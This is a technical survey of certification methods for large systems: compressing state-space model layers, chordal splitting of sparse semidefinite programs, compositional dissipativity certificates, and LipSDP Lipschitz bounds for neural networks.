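Deep state-space models process long sequences with layers that each contain a linear dynamical system followed by nonlinear functions. If the linear system's matrices are fixed after training, balanced truncation and its error bound apply to that system.

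Ordinary training often produces layers with few states that can be discarded. Schwerdtner, Berman and Peherstorfer (2025), in *Hankel Singular Value Regularization for Highly Compressible State Space Models*, found that the Hankel singular values of trained layers decay slowly, so they added the sum of these values to the training loss. The table gives test accuracy in per cent after truncation, without retraining.

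| Task | 60% of states removed, ordinary | 60% removed, regularised | 80% removed, ordinary | 80% removed, regularised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 91.3 | 99.5 | 11.1 | 98.9 |
| Greyscale photographs | 71.3 | 81.8 | 21.1 | 81.4 |
| Film reviews | 71.5 | 87.3 | 51.3 | 87.0 |
| Long path-finding | 56.1 | 87.7 | 50.2 | 54.0 |

On the path-finding task, where guessing gives 50 per cent, regularisation no longer helps much at 80 per cent.

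Chahine, Rus and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models*, truncate the layers early in training instead. On an image-classification task, cutting each layer from 384 states to about 93 lowered accuracy from 86.5 to 85.7 per cent, while a model that had the smaller size from the start reached only 81.8 per cent. When they tested Hankel regularisation on handwritten digits, training ran at about 6 per cent of normal speed and accuracy was lower even before truncation. Training time depends on the implementation, however, and Schwerdtner and colleagues use a block structure that lets them compute the Gramians in time proportional to n².

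*AIRE-Prune* (2026) argues against balancing because it destroys the diagonal matrices that make these layers fast, and removes individual states instead. Schwerdtner and colleagues use an eigenvalue decomposition to restore the diagonal form after truncation. Selective models such as Mamba are harder to reduce because their matrices depend on the input. Chahine and colleagues propose averaging the dynamics over inputs before truncation, but the classical bound would then apply to the averaged system, not to the model.

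A bound for the whole network has to pass through the nonlinear layers. Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *A Deep State-Space Model Compression Method using Upper Bound on Output Error*, derive one for layers with quadratic outputs. If eᵢ is the error after layer i, then

eᵢ ≤ ω[(1 + κᵢ)eᵢ₋₁ + dᵢ],

where dᵢ is the new error from reducing layer i and κᵢ bounds how much the layer amplifies an incoming error. The 1 comes from the residual connection, which adds the layer's input to its output, and ω is the Lipschitz constant of the normalisation that follows.

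The bound still holds for nonlinear layers, but it becomes too large to certify much. Normalisation divides by the square root of its input's variance plus a small constant ε₀, so ω can be about 1/√ε₀. For ε₀ = 10⁻⁵, a common choice, this is about 316. The bound then allows an error in the first of four layers to grow by a factor of 10¹⁰, even if every κᵢ is zero. Sakamoto and Sato say that the bound can be "highly conservative".

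They use it to decide how many states each layer should keep. Early layers should keep more because their errors pass through more layers. On film reviews, a four-layer model with 16 states in each layer reached 76.2 per cent accuracy, while one with 32, 16, 12 and 4 states reached 82.1 per cent. With 96, 48, 36 and 12 states, the compressed model matched the original's 86.7 per cent and had 83,650 parameters instead of 207,490.

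Giving each layer's reduction error its own uncertain block, as in the feedback loop above, may be better for a certificate. The SDP could then bound their combined effect instead of multiplying worst cases, but it would need quadratic constraints for the normalisation and the other nonlinear functions.

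## When does sparsity make a large system cheap to certify?

Many large systems, such as power grids, consist of small subsystems that are each linked to only a few others. The standard formulation of their certificates eliminates the signals that travel along these links, so it produces a full matrix instead of one that is mostly zeros.

### Keeping the links in the program

Let each subsystem have its own uncertain block, with input pᵢ and output qᵢ. The subsystem also receives a signal wᵢ from its neighbours and sends them zᵢ. Stacking these signals for all N subsystems gives

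p = G₁q + G₂w,  z = G₃q + G₄w,  q = Δ(p),  w = Γz.

G₁ to G₄ are frequency responses with one diagonal block per subsystem, and Γ is a matrix of zeros and ones that records which output feeds which input. Eliminating w and z leaves the lumped system

p = (G₁ + G₂(I − ΓG₄)⁻¹ΓG₃) q.

Γ may have few nonzero entries, but the inverse of I − ΓG₄ is usually full. When the gains are small enough, the inverse equals I + ΓG₄ + (ΓG₄)² + …, where the kth power represents signals that have crossed k links. In a chain of four subsystems, the first has no direct link to the last, but its signals reach the last in three steps, so the lumped matrix has a nonzero entry for that pair.

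Andersen and colleagues avoid the inverse by leaving w in the problem and giving the links a quadratic constraint of their own:

−x|w − Γz|² ≥ 0, with x > 0.

The left-hand side is zero if w = Γz and negative otherwise, so only signals that obey the links satisfy the constraint. The frequency condition now requires

σ(p, q) − x|w − Γz|²

to be negative for all q and w that are not both zero, after substituting for p and z. The matrix of this quadratic form has more rows than the lumped one, but most of its entries are zero if each subsystem has few links.

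The change loses no accuracy, because the sparse inequality is feasible exactly when the lumped one is. Andersen, Hansson and colleagues (2012) prove this in *Distributed Robust Stability Analysis of Interconnected Uncertain Systems*. We can write w as the value that obeys the links for the given q, plus a deviation u. If u = 0, the sparse inequality reduces to the lumped one, so any solution of the sparse inequality also solves the lumped one. Conversely, if the lumped inequality holds, the sparse one holds for large enough x. A nonzero u adds terms of either sign, but it also adds −x|(I − ΓG₄)u|², which outweighs them when x is large enough. Since x only has to be large, a single number suffices for the whole network. The original formulation allowed a full matrix of weights in place of x, which would have made the inequality dense again.

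If the links themselves are uncertain, the lumped inequality is already sparse, because each link's signal passes through an uncertain block and so the standard formulation never eliminates it.

### Splitting a sparse inequality

A solver can exploit zeros in the matrix by replacing the large matrix inequality with several small ones. Whether the replacement is exact depends on where the zeros are. Their pattern can be described by a graph with one node for each row of the matrix and an edge between two nodes if the corresponding off-diagonal entry may be nonzero. A clique is a set of nodes that are all joined to each other, and it is maximal if no other node is joined to all of them. The graph is chordal if every cycle of four or more nodes has a chord, which is an edge between two nodes that are not neighbours in the cycle.

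The central theorem is that a matrix with a chordal sparsity pattern is positive semidefinite exactly when it is a sum of positive semidefinite matrices, each of which is zero outside the rows and columns of one maximal clique. Agler, Helton, McCullough and Rodman published this result in 1988.

Take a chain of four subsystems with one state each and, to keep the numbers simple, no uncertainty:

xᵢ' = −xᵢ + k(xᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ₊₁), with k > 0.

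The end subsystems have only one neighbour. For V = x₁² + x₂² + x₃² + x₄² to fall along every motion, the matrix

[2, −2k, 0, 0; −2k, 2, −2k, 0; 0, −2k, 2, −2k; 0, 0, −2k, 2]

must be positive definite. The maximal cliques are {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3, 4}. Subsystems 2 and 3 each belong to two cliques, so their diagonal entries have to be divided. Let s be the part of subsystem 2's entry that goes to the first piece, and t the part of subsystem 3's entry that goes to the last. The three pieces are

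[2, −2k; −2k, s],  [2 − s, −2k; −2k, 2 − t],  [t, −2k; −2k, 2].

The first and last pieces are positive semidefinite if s and t are at least 2k². Setting both to 2k² leaves the most for the middle piece, which then requires 2 − 2k² ≥ 2k, or k ≤ (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.618. The chain loses stability at the same value, so the split adds no conservatism. But s and t must be unknowns in the program. If the engineer instead halves the shared entries, the middle piece is not positive semidefinite for k above 0.5.

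Linking subsystems 4 and 1 with gain −k closes the chain into a ring, a cycle of four links without a chord. The full matrix inequality proves stability for every k below 0.707, and this bound is exact. Splitting the ring into its links cannot prove stability beyond k = 0.5, because the diagonal entries of each link's piece must add up to at least 4k, and those of all four pieces to at least 16k, while the diagonal of the full matrix adds up to only 8. *Chordal and factor-width decompositions for scalable semidefinite and polynomial optimization* (Zheng, Fantuzzi and Papachristodoulou, 2021) notes that every non-chordal pattern has some positive semidefinite matrices that do not split.

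Treating the entry for subsystems 1 and 3 as if it could be nonzero fixes this by adding the missing chord. The cliques are then {1, 2, 3} and {1, 3, 4}, and the theorem holds. These added entries are called fill-in, because they are the zeros that become nonzero during a Cholesky factorisation. The amount of fill-in depends on the order of elimination. In a star-shaped network, eliminating the outer nodes first creates none, while eliminating the centre first fills the whole matrix. Finding the order with the least fill-in is NP-complete, so solvers use heuristics. In the networks that Andersen and colleagues tested, fill-in was only about 1 per cent.

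### Chains and a network of 500 subsystems

For a chain of N subsystems with one uncertain parameter each, the lumped inequality has N rows and the sparse one has 3N − 2. The sparse inequality splits into 2N − 2 cliques of at most four rows each. With four subsystems, the sparse form replaces one four-row matrix with six such cliques, which is no improvement.

Andersen and colleagues timed the lumped (dense) and sparse forms on chains of increasing length, at one frequency and with ten trials per length. They solved the lumped form with SeDuMi and SDPT3, and the sparse form with DSDP and SMCP, which exploit zeros in the matrices. SMCP on the sparse form was the fastest combination only for chains of more than 70 subsystems. The solver mattered as much as the formulation. SDPT3 and SeDuMi took much longer on the sparse form than on the lumped form, because they had to handle a larger matrix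 without using its zeros.

In recent tests, too, the split form was faster only on larger problems. *Sparse Sum-of-Squares Layers for Certified Learning* (2026) reports that it first beat the full form at problem sizes of 96, 160 and 224 in three sets of random chordal problems. At those sizes, the full form took only 5 to 8 per cent longer.

The 500-subsystem network of Andersen and colleagues, the earlier example of slow frequency gridding, is a scale-free tree, which has no cycles and a few hubs with many links. Of its subsystems, 478 have at most five links and six have more than ten. The table gives solution times in seconds at a single frequency, over ten sets of randomly generated subsystems.

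| Solver | Form | Average time | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDPT3 | Lumped | 5,640 | 530 |
| SeDuMi | Lumped | 2,760 | 284 |
| DSDP | Sparse | 167 | 28 |
| SMCP | Sparse | 33 | 6 |

At these rates, a sweep over 100 frequencies would take 55 minutes with SMCP and more than three days with SeDuMi. The lumped analysis could certify the test systems, so the times do not measure how quickly the solvers detect an infeasible problem.

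The method has to check stability on a grid of frequencies, which leaves the frequencies between grid points unchecked. The KYP lemma would cover all frequencies, but it would bring back the full matrix P and destroy the sparsity.

### Dividing the work among processors

Once the inequality is split into pieces, different computers can solve them. Khoshfetrat Pakazad, Hansson and colleagues (2014) did this in *Distributed Robustness Analysis of Interconnected Uncertain Systems Using Chordal Decomposition* for a network of 500 subsystems generated by the same procedure. After fill-in, the inequality had 579 cliques, and each went to its own processor. Ninety-four per cent of the pieces had fewer than 50 rows and 50 unknowns, but the largest had 210 rows and 170 unknowns.

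A processor needs the models of the subsystems in its clique. It must also agree with neighbouring processors on the unknowns they share, such as s and t in the chain of four. Most processors needed the models of fewer than 10 subsystems, although one needed 52. Limiting how widely models are shared matters if the subsystems belong to different companies that do not want to reveal their designs to a central computer.

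The distributed method was only slightly faster. It converged in 14 iterations and took 1,623 seconds with 579 processors in parallel, while the lumped form took 2,760 seconds on one computer. SMCP took 33 seconds on the same kind of network, so a sparse solver on one machine is probably the better choice for an owner who is allowed to see all the models.

Part of the reason is that each processor had to solve its own semidefinite program in every iteration. *Distributed Semidefinite Programming with Application to Large-scale System Analysis* (Khoshfetrat Pakazad, Hansson and colleagues, 2015) instead distributes the steps of an interior-point method. It arranges the cliques in a tree and passes messages from the leaves to the root and back. Each processor then factorises one fairly small matrix per iteration and exchanges messages with its neighbours twelve times.

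Messages have to travel the height of the tree, so if the longest path from the root has h edges, each iteration takes 12h sequential steps. A chain of 500 subsystems has 998 cliques in a row. Even with the root in the middle, h is 499, so each iteration takes almost 6,000 sequential steps, however many processors are available.

### Restricting P instead of sampling frequencies

An engineer who wants a certificate without frequency gaps can keep P but require it to be sparse. If P is block-diagonal, with one block Pᵢ per subsystem, then AᵀP + PA has nonzero blocks only where two subsystems are linked. The energy function becomes a sum of the terms xᵢᵀPᵢxᵢ.

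Zheng and colleagues tested this on a star in which every outer subsystem is linked only to a central one. Each subsystem has 10 states. The table gives the time in seconds that Mosek took on a laptop.

| Subsystems | Total states | Without splitting | With splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| 50 | 500 | 14.9 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 86.1 | 1.21 |
| 200 | 2,000 | 498 | 3.55 |

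Both columns use the block-diagonal P, so the difference between them comes from splitting the inequality. Restricting P to this form also helps by reducing the number of unknowns. With 2,000 states, a full P would have about two million, while the 200 blocks have 11,000 in total.

For a chain of nonlinear subsystems with cubic dynamics, an ordinary sum-of-squares program took 262 seconds with 20 subsystems and ran out of memory with 30. A sparse version, whose energy function couples only nearby subsystems, took 1.4 seconds with 50.

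Unlike the link constraint of Andersen and colleagues, a block-diagonal P can make the certificate more conservative. Each diagonal block of AᵀP + PA involves only one subsystem, so the inequality can hold only if every subsystem is stable on its own. The system

x₁' = x₁ − 3x₂,  x₂' = 3x₁ − 2x₂

is stable because the second state restrains the first, but no diagonal P can prove it. Zheng and colleagues' test systems were random ones constructed so that a block-diagonal P existed. For some classes of stable systems one always exists, but choosing a sparse pattern for P in a general network remains an open problem.

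*Dissipativity-Based Distributed Stability Analysis for Networks with Heterogeneous Nonlinear Agents* (Jang, LoCicero and Bridgeman, 2025) applied chordal splitting to swarms of drones with six states each. A single semidefinite program for the whole swarm needed more than 1 terabyte of memory once the swarm exceeded 60 drones. A second method was much faster. It first describes each drone by a quadratic inequality between its inputs and outputs, then checks one inequality for the network. Splitting the network inequality into cliques was faster still for swarms of more than 240 drones. In the 100-drone swarm, the sparsity pattern was chordal without any fill-in and had 99 cliques of two drones each.

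### Hubs, grids and dense networks

How much a hub enlarges the cliques depends on the formulation. In the star network, AᵀP + PA contains no products between two outer subsystems, so every clique consists of the centre and one other subsystem. The link constraint, however, squares w − Γz. A hub with d links has d incoming signals, and each signal it sends out may depend on all of them. Squaring multiplies these signals with each other, which creates a clique of at least d + 2 rows. The 210-row piece in the 500-subsystem network presumably comes from its largest hub.

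Cliques can also be large when each subsystem has few links. In a 100 by 100 grid, each subsystem has at most four neighbours, but the grid has so many cycles that any choice of fill-in produces a clique of at least 101 subsystems. For random networks with an average of three or more links per subsystem, the largest clique after fill-in almost always grows in proportion to N.

The pattern of nonzero weights matters more than their number. A fully connected recurrent network is a single clique, so splitting the semidefinite constraint by clique cannot help. Randomly deleting 99 per cent of the weights in a network of 1,000 neurons would still leave each neuron with about ten inputs, and fill-in would probably restore a very large clique. Splitting helps more in a feedforward network because its layers form a chain, which chordal versions of LipSDP exploit. However, each clique contains whole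 layers, so its size grows with their width.

Large cliques also have large overlaps. When two cliques share c rows, dividing the shared entries adds c(c+1)/2 unknowns. This is one unknown per overlap in the chain of four, but 5,050 for an overlap of 100 rows. In the distributed experiment, splitting raised the number of unknowns from 1,498 to 9,894.

Even with small cliques, the Newton matrix can limit a solver that works on the sparse inequality without splitting it. With one weight per subsystem and the scalar x, this matrix has N + 1 rows and is generally full. It takes 2 megabytes of memory for 500 subsystems but 80 gigabytes for 100,000. Splitting can also remove this limit, because the entry for two unknowns is then nonzero only if they appear in the same piece. For a long chain of one-state subsystems with V fixed as above, the only unknowns are the numbers that split the diagonal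 entries between pieces. Each shares a piece only with the one before it and the one after it, so the Newton matrix has three nonzero diagonals and the time to factorise it grows in proportion to N.

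## Can subsystems be certified separately and the results combined?

A compositional certificate combines separate proofs for the subsystems, whereas the clique method splits one large inequality for the whole network. Each subsystem's proof bounds how its output can respond to its input, and a small matrix inequality combines these bounds into a proof for the network.

### Storage functions and supply rates

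Let subsystem i have state xᵢ, input uᵢ and output yᵢ. A supply rate is a function σᵢ(uᵢ, yᵢ), here a quadratic expression like the one in an IQC. A storage function Vᵢ(xᵢ) is zero at xᵢ = 0, never negative, and satisfies

Vᵢ' ≤ σᵢ(uᵢ, yᵢ)

for every state and input. The subsystem is then dissipative: it stores no more than its supply rate provides. In an electrical circuit, Vᵢ could be the energy in the capacitors and coils, and σᵢ the voltage times the current.

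The network connects the subsystems through a matrix M, with u = My. Suppose there are positive weights dᵢ such that, with u = My, the sum of the terms dᵢσᵢ(uᵢ, yᵢ) is negative for every nonzero y. Then V = d₁V₁ + … + d_N V_N decreases whenever any output is nonzero. The condition on the sum is an LMI in the weights with one row per output, regardless of how many states the subsystems have.

For 100 subsystems with ten states, one input and one output each, a full P would again need a Newton matrix of 2 terabytes. With supply rates chosen in advance, the compositional method solves 100 programs with 55 unknowns each and one with 100 unknowns. None of their Newton matrices exceeds 80 kilobytes.

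### The secant criterion

Take a ring of N subsystems

xᵢ' = −xᵢ + γᵢuᵢ,  yᵢ = xᵢ,

in which each output feeds the next subsystem and the last output returns to the first with a minus sign, so that u₁ = −y_N. The storage function Vᵢ = xᵢ²/(2γᵢ) gives

Vᵢ' = uᵢyᵢ − yᵢ²/γᵢ.

For three subsystems with gain 2 and weight 1 each, the supply rates add up to

y₁y₂ + y₂y₃ − y₁y₃ − ½(y₁² + y₂² + y₃²) = −½(y₁ − y₂ + y₃)².

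This sum is never positive, and any smaller common gain makes it strictly negative. The ring is therefore stable if the common gain is below 2, which means the product of the gains is below 8.

For N subsystems with equal gains γ, the same calculation requires γ cos(π/N) < 1. Unequal gains need unequal weights. With gains 6, 1 and 1, equal weights fail, but the weights 4, 2 and 7 work. In general, suitable weights exist exactly when

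γ₁γ₂…γ_N < sec(π/N)^N.

This is the secant criterion. *A Passivity-Based Stability Criterion for a Class of Interconnected Systems* (Arcak and Sontag, 2007) extends it from rings to general networks. The limit is 8 for N = 3, 4 for N = 4 and about 1.65 for N = 10. The criterion is exact for the ring above with equal gains, because the characteristic polynomial (s + 1)^N + γ^N has the root −1 + γe^(jπ/N), whose real part reaches zero at the limit.

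The small-gain theorem limits the product of the subsystem gains to 1. Its supply rate γᵢ²uᵢ² − yᵢ² does not depend on the signs of uᵢ and yᵢ, like the gain multiplier in the one-state loop, so the certificate must also cover a ring with positive feedback, which loses stability when the product reaches 1. The sign of the feedback matters less in long rings, and at N = 100 the secant limit is only 1.05. *A Generalisation of the Secant Criterion* (2023) derives both limits from one condition for linear rings.

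Arcak and Sontag's theorem also covers nonlinear subsystems, such as the proteins in a signalling chain where the last inhibits the first. The gains must then hold over the whole range of states. In one of their examples, the feedback function has slope −7.5 at the equilibrium, so the product of the gains there is 7.5 and the equilibrium is stable. Slightly away from the equilibrium, the slope steepens to about −15, and a simulation shows an oscillation that does not die out.

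### Negotiating the supply rates

In the three-subsystem ring, choosing the gain supply rate in advance lowers the provable limit from 8 to 1. The loss can be larger in networks where M is skew-symmetric (Mᵀ = −M). If every subsystem has the supply rate uᵢyᵢ, the supply rates add up to yᵀMy, which is zero for any number of subsystems and any link strength. *Data-Driven Safety Certificates of Infinite Networks with Unknown Models and Interconnection Topologies* (2025) points out that small-gain conditions do not generally scale this way.

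Fixing the supply rates early does less harm if the engineer can still choose the links between subsystems. *Model-Based and Data-Driven Hierarchical Control and Topology Co-Design for Robust Networked Systems* (2026) designs the local controllers first, fixes their certificates, and then designs the network based on those certificates.

If the network is given, the supply rates can be unknowns too. In *Compositional Performance Certification of Interconnected Systems using ADMM*, Meissen, Lessard and colleagues (2014) write each supply rate as [uᵢ; yᵢ]ᵀXᵢ[uᵢ; yᵢ]. They search for the matrices Xᵢ with the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which solves an optimisation problem in parts and corrects the disagreement between them. Each subsystem has a proposed matrix Zᵢ and a correction Λᵢ, and the method repeats three steps.

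1. For each subsystem, a local program finds the matrix Xᵢ closest to Zᵢ − Λᵢ for which the subsystem is provably dissipative.
2. A central program checks whether these Xᵢ together satisfy the network inequality. If they do, the search ends with a valid certificate. If not, the program finds new proposals Zᵢ that satisfy the inequality and are as close as possible to Xᵢ + Λᵢ.
3. The method adds the remaining difference Xᵢ − Zᵢ to Λᵢ.

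The local programs can run in parallel, and the central program needs only the matrices Xᵢ, not the subsystem models. Topcu, Packard and Murray had earlier split the problem in a similar way in *Compositional Stability Analysis Based on Dual Decomposition*, but they used only scaled gains as supply rates.

Meissen and colleagues first tested the method on 100 random skew-symmetric networks of 50 lightly damped subsystems. It certified all of them within 65 iterations without being given the supply rate uᵢyᵢ, which would have worked. It also certified 200 networks of 100 nonlinear subsystems within 48 iterations, and 90 per cent of them in fewer than 15. A direct search for all the storage functions at once became intractable beyond 16 subsystems with polynomial dynamics, or 6 with rational dynamics (ratios of polynomials), while ADMM handled 200 subsystems with rational dynamics. All of these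 networks were built to have a certificate, so the results measure how fast the search is, not how often real networks have one.

ADMM can also stall. For a platoon of 20 vehicles, the local and central conditions allowed only one value for some entries of the Xᵢ, and the iterations approached these values without reaching them. Meissen and colleagues set those entries by hand, and ADMM then converged in a few iterations.

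### What separate storage functions lose

Meissen and colleagues prove that, for linear subsystems, negotiation succeeds on exactly the same networks as a joint search for a block-diagonal P, provided that no subsystem feeds directly back to itself and the inputs of each subsystem are linearly independent. Any remaining conservatism comes from requiring P to be block-diagonal.

The loss can be considerable even in a ring of three. If the subsystems decay at rates 1, 1 and 10 instead of all at rate 1, the ring is stable as long as the product of the gains is below 24.2. But Arcak's *Diagonal Stability for a Class of Interconnected Passive Systems* shows that the secant criterion is necessary and sufficient for a diagonal P to exist, whatever the decay rates, so no choice of quadratic supply rates can raise the provable limit above 8.

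Performance bounds have the same problem. Meissen and colleagues connect 1/(s + 1) and 2/(5s + 1) in negative feedback. A disturbance enters the first subsystem, whose output is also the output of the loop. The true gain is about 0.862, but separate storage functions cannot prove a bound below 1. The inequality they must satisfy has to hold in every state, including those with x₂ = 0, where it reduces to the inequality for the first subsystem alone, which has gain 1. Adding a term in x₁x₂ to the storage function would remove this obstacle.

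Dynamic multipliers can recover the loss. With third-order filters, the same method certifies a gain of 0.863. But the network inequality then needs its own matrix P for the filter states and is no longer small. For 30 subsystems, each with one input, one output and five filter functions, Meissen and colleagues count 47,490 unknowns, and the Newton matrix for these takes 18 gigabytes.

In the platoon, the certified gain from a force on the last vehicle to the speed of the first is 0.71. The largest gain that Meissen and colleagues found by trying linear control laws is 0.49, so the certificate overstates the true worst case by at most 45 per cent.

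### Networks with symmetry

Subsystems can share a weight if a symmetry of the network maps them to one another. In the ring with equal gains, moving every subsystem one place along and flipping one sign leaves the equations unchanged, so if a set of weights satisfies the condition, every shifted set does too. The average over all shifts also satisfies it, because the condition is linear in the weights. This average gives every subsystem the same weight, so only one weight has to be found instead of N.

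*Symmetry Reduction* (Arcak, Meissen and Packard, 2016) applies this to any graph by grouping subsystems into orbits. Two subsystems belong to the same orbit if some rearrangement that preserves the graph moves one to the other. A star has two orbits, the centre and the outer subsystems. If the star has 200 subsystems with one input and one output each, the supply rates have 6 unknown entries instead of 600.

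The subsystems in an orbit can differ as long as they share input-output properties, according to the dissertation *Compositional Stability, Performance, and Safety Certification of Interconnected Systems*. Two different generators can use the same supply rate if each is dissipative with respect to it, although each still needs its own proof.

### Tests that involve only neighbours

The network inequality still has to be solved centrally. Lestas and Vinnicombe (2006) replace it with one local test per subsystem in *Scalable Decentralized Robust Stability Certificates for Networks of Interconnected Heterogeneous Dynamical Systems*. An earlier conference version, *A distributed Nyquist criterion for heterogeneous networks*, gives the method for linear subsystems that have one input and one output and are connected by symmetric links.

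The engineer must first scale the links so that the matrix of their absolute values has no singular value above 1, for example by dividing each input by the number of neighbours. For each subsystem, the engineer then multiplies its frequency response by those of its neighbours and draws a convex region in the complex plane that contains these products and zero. The network is stable if all the regions, at every frequency, lie strictly on the same side of a single straight line through the point 1. Once the subsystems' owners have agreed on the line, each can check their own subsystem's region without knowing the network beyond its neighbours.

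If every subsystem is k/(s + 1) with k > 0, the test proves stability for k < 1, which is the exact limit when the scaled links are positive and have norm 1. In other networks the test is conservative, partly because it checks only the loops between pairs of neighbours and uses the same line for all frequencies. Pates and Vinnicombe develop a related approach for designing controllers from local models in *Scalable Design of Heterogeneous Networks*.

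### Adding a subsystem

With the line test, a new subsystem adds one region, and its neighbours have to redraw theirs. Agarwal, Sivaranjani and colleagues (2019), in *Distributed Synthesis of Local Controllers for Networked Systems with Arbitrary Interconnection Topologies*, aim to leave all earlier proofs untouched. They number the subsystems and test whether the network's matrix W is positive definite one block row at a time:

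M₁ = W₁₁,  Mᵢ = Wᵢᵢ − Σ WᵢₖMₖ⁻¹Wₖᵢ,

where the sum runs over k < i. If every Mᵢ is positive definite, they conclude that W is too. A newcomer needs only the matrices of its neighbours, so its program does not grow with the network. Agarwal and colleagues note that the result depends on the numbering and that their controllers are more conservative than centrally designed ones.

The recursion has a more serious problem, because it ignores fill-in. It is correct if each subsystem has at most one neighbour later in the order, as in a chain numbered from one end. For a hub followed by two outer subsystems, it can accept a matrix that is not positive definite. The matrix

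[1, 0.8, 0.8; 0.8, 1, 0; 0.8, 0, 1]

passes with M₁ = 1 and M₂ = M₃ = 0.36, yet its smallest eigenvalue is about −0.13. Numbering the hub last gives M₃ = −0.28 and exposes the failure. Agarwal and colleagues' own example includes subsystems with two later neighbours, so the recursion alone does not prove that its network is passive. A correct test for a newcomer uses the part of W⁻¹ that belongs to its neighbours. That part can be small, but it depends on the whole existing network.

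### Networks with learned components

A safer way to keep updates local is to reserve margin for every link. Saccani, Massai and Ferrari-Trecate (2026), in *Distributed Performance Boosting through Neural Control for Plug-and-Play Networks*, do this for neural controllers that exchange signals with their neighbours. Each controller has a storage function that proves a gain limit γᵢ for any values of its trained parameters. The limits must be small enough to give the connected controllers a prescribed overall gain.

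Saccani and colleagues offer two rules for choosing the limits. The local rule uses only the total strength of the links into and out of each controller, and the network-wide rule uses the norm of the whole link matrix. In an example with two controllers and the same setting for both rules, the local rule allows gains of 0.371 and 0.381, while the network-wide rule allows 0.458 for each. The comparison depends on that setting, which the engineer can choose freely. At its best values, the local rule allows almost 0.53 and 0.63 and the network-wide rule about 0.58 for each, so neither is better for both controllers.

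When a subsystem joins or leaves, the local rule changes the gain limits only for the newcomer and for neighbours whose link totals change, and existing controllers keep their trained parameters. The network-wide rule generally requires updating the limits for every subsystem, unless the engineer has prepared a bound that covers all expected networks. Both rules assume that ordinary controllers already keep the network stable after each change. Saccani and colleagues tested the approach in simulation on a direct-current microgrid, where the neural controllers improved the voltage response.

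In Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, the storage functions themselves are neural networks. From one time step to the next, each must satisfy

Vᵢ(next) ≤ Σ γᵢⱼVⱼ + ψ|dᵢ|,

where the sum covers subsystem i and its neighbours, dᵢ is the disturbance, and the coefficients γᵢⱼ add up to less than 1. Without disturbances, the largest Vᵢ in the network then shrinks at every step. A neural-network verifier checks each subsystem separately, so the certificate does not depend on a semidefinite program. But because the coefficients are positive and ignore the signs of the links, the method gives up the advantage that the secant criterion has over the small-gain theorem.

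If the dynamics are also learned, the inequality needs a margin for the model's error. Zhou and colleagues measure the error on a grid and use Lipschitz constants to bound it between grid points, which requires a known Lipschitz bound for the real system. The grid covers the states of a subsystem and its neighbours. A microgrid node with three states, two neighbours and one disturbance needs 10 billion grid points at ten points per dimension. The computation per subsystem therefore depends on the size of its neighbourhood rather than the network, but it grows exponentially with the number of neighbours.

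Zhou and colleagues also reuse certificates when every neighbourhood in a new network matches one in a verified network. Their definition pairs each new subsystem with a different verified one. Read strictly, this rules out networks larger than the verified one. But the proof only requires the pairing to be one-to-one within each neighbourhood, so a ring of six identical subsystems can reuse the certificates of a ring of three. *Neural Vector Lyapunov-Razumikhin Certificates for Delayed Interconnected Systems* (2026) extends the reuse to systems with delays. *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (Zhou, Wu and Yang, 2026) extends it to robots whose neighbours change as they move.

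New subsystems can be added without rechecking the old ones only if the old ones do not react to the new ones. This condition holds when a car joins the back of a platoon in which each driver watches only the car ahead. It fails in a microgrid, where power flows both ways along a link. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) lists certificates for networks whose links are both unknown and changing as an open research problem.

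## How large a feedforward network can be certified?

The layers of a feedforward network form a chain, so engineers can use either approach described above, splitting one large inequality or combining small ones, to find an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant L. For a classifier, Fazlyab and colleagues show that if the winning class's score on an input exceeds every other class's by at least m, no perturbation of that input smaller than m/(√2 L) can change the answer. Halving the bound on L therefore doubles the guaranteed radius.

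A feedforward network has no state, so its semidefinite program has no matrix P. The only unknowns in LipSDP are the bound and the constraint weights, usually one weight per neuron.

### From one hidden layer to many

Take a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = W₂φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂. If the input changes by d, the inputs of the hidden neurons change by W₁d, and the biases cancel. Let e be the change in the hidden neurons' outputs. The incremental quadratic constraint for slopes between 0 and 1, with weights on the diagonal of T, is

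2eᵀT(W₁d − e) ≥ 0.

The output changes by W₂e, and the certificate has to prove that |W₂e|² ≤ ρ|d|². It is enough that

|W₂e|² − ρ|d|² + 2eᵀT(W₁d − e) ≤ 0

for all vectors d and e, because the last term is nonnegative for any change that the real network can produce. In matrix form, the condition is

[−ρI, W₁ᵀT; TW₁, W₂ᵀW₂ − 2T] ⪯ 0,

where ⪯ 0 means negative semidefinite. LipSDP searches for the T that allows the smallest ρ, and the bound on the Lipschitz constant is √ρ.

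With several hidden layers, layer k has its own output change eₖ and weights Tₖ. Its constraint is 2eₖᵀTₖ(Wₖeₖ₋₁ − eₖ) ≥ 0, with e₀ = d. Since each constraint involves only two neighbouring layers, the matrix is block-tridiagonal, with nonzero blocks only on the diagonal and directly beside it. For two hidden layers, the condition is

[−ρI, W₁ᵀT₁, 0; T₁W₁, −2T₁, W₂ᵀT₂; 0, T₂W₂, W₃ᵀW₃ − 2T₂] ⪯ 0.

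The matrix has one row for each input and each hidden neuron.

### Two networks with two neurons

The network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which computes the absolute value of x, has W₁ = [1; −1] and W₂ = [1, 1]. The simplest bound on a Lipschitz constant is the product of the norms of the weight matrices. Both norms are √2 here, so this bound is 2. LipSDP proves the true constant, 1, with weight 1 on each neuron, as shown earlier.

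Changing one sign gives ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x. The true Lipschitz constant is still 1 and the norm product is still 2, but now LipSDP cannot prove a bound below 2. Let a and b be the changes in the two ReLU outputs when x changes by d. The constraints are a(d − a) ≥ 0 and b(−d − b) ≥ 0, and a = d with b = −d satisfies both. The output then changes by a − b = 2d. The real network cannot do this, because both neurons would have to be active at once and their inputs have opposite signs. LipSDP cannot exclude this case because it constrains each neuron separately. In the first network, the output changes by a + b, so the same two changes cancel.

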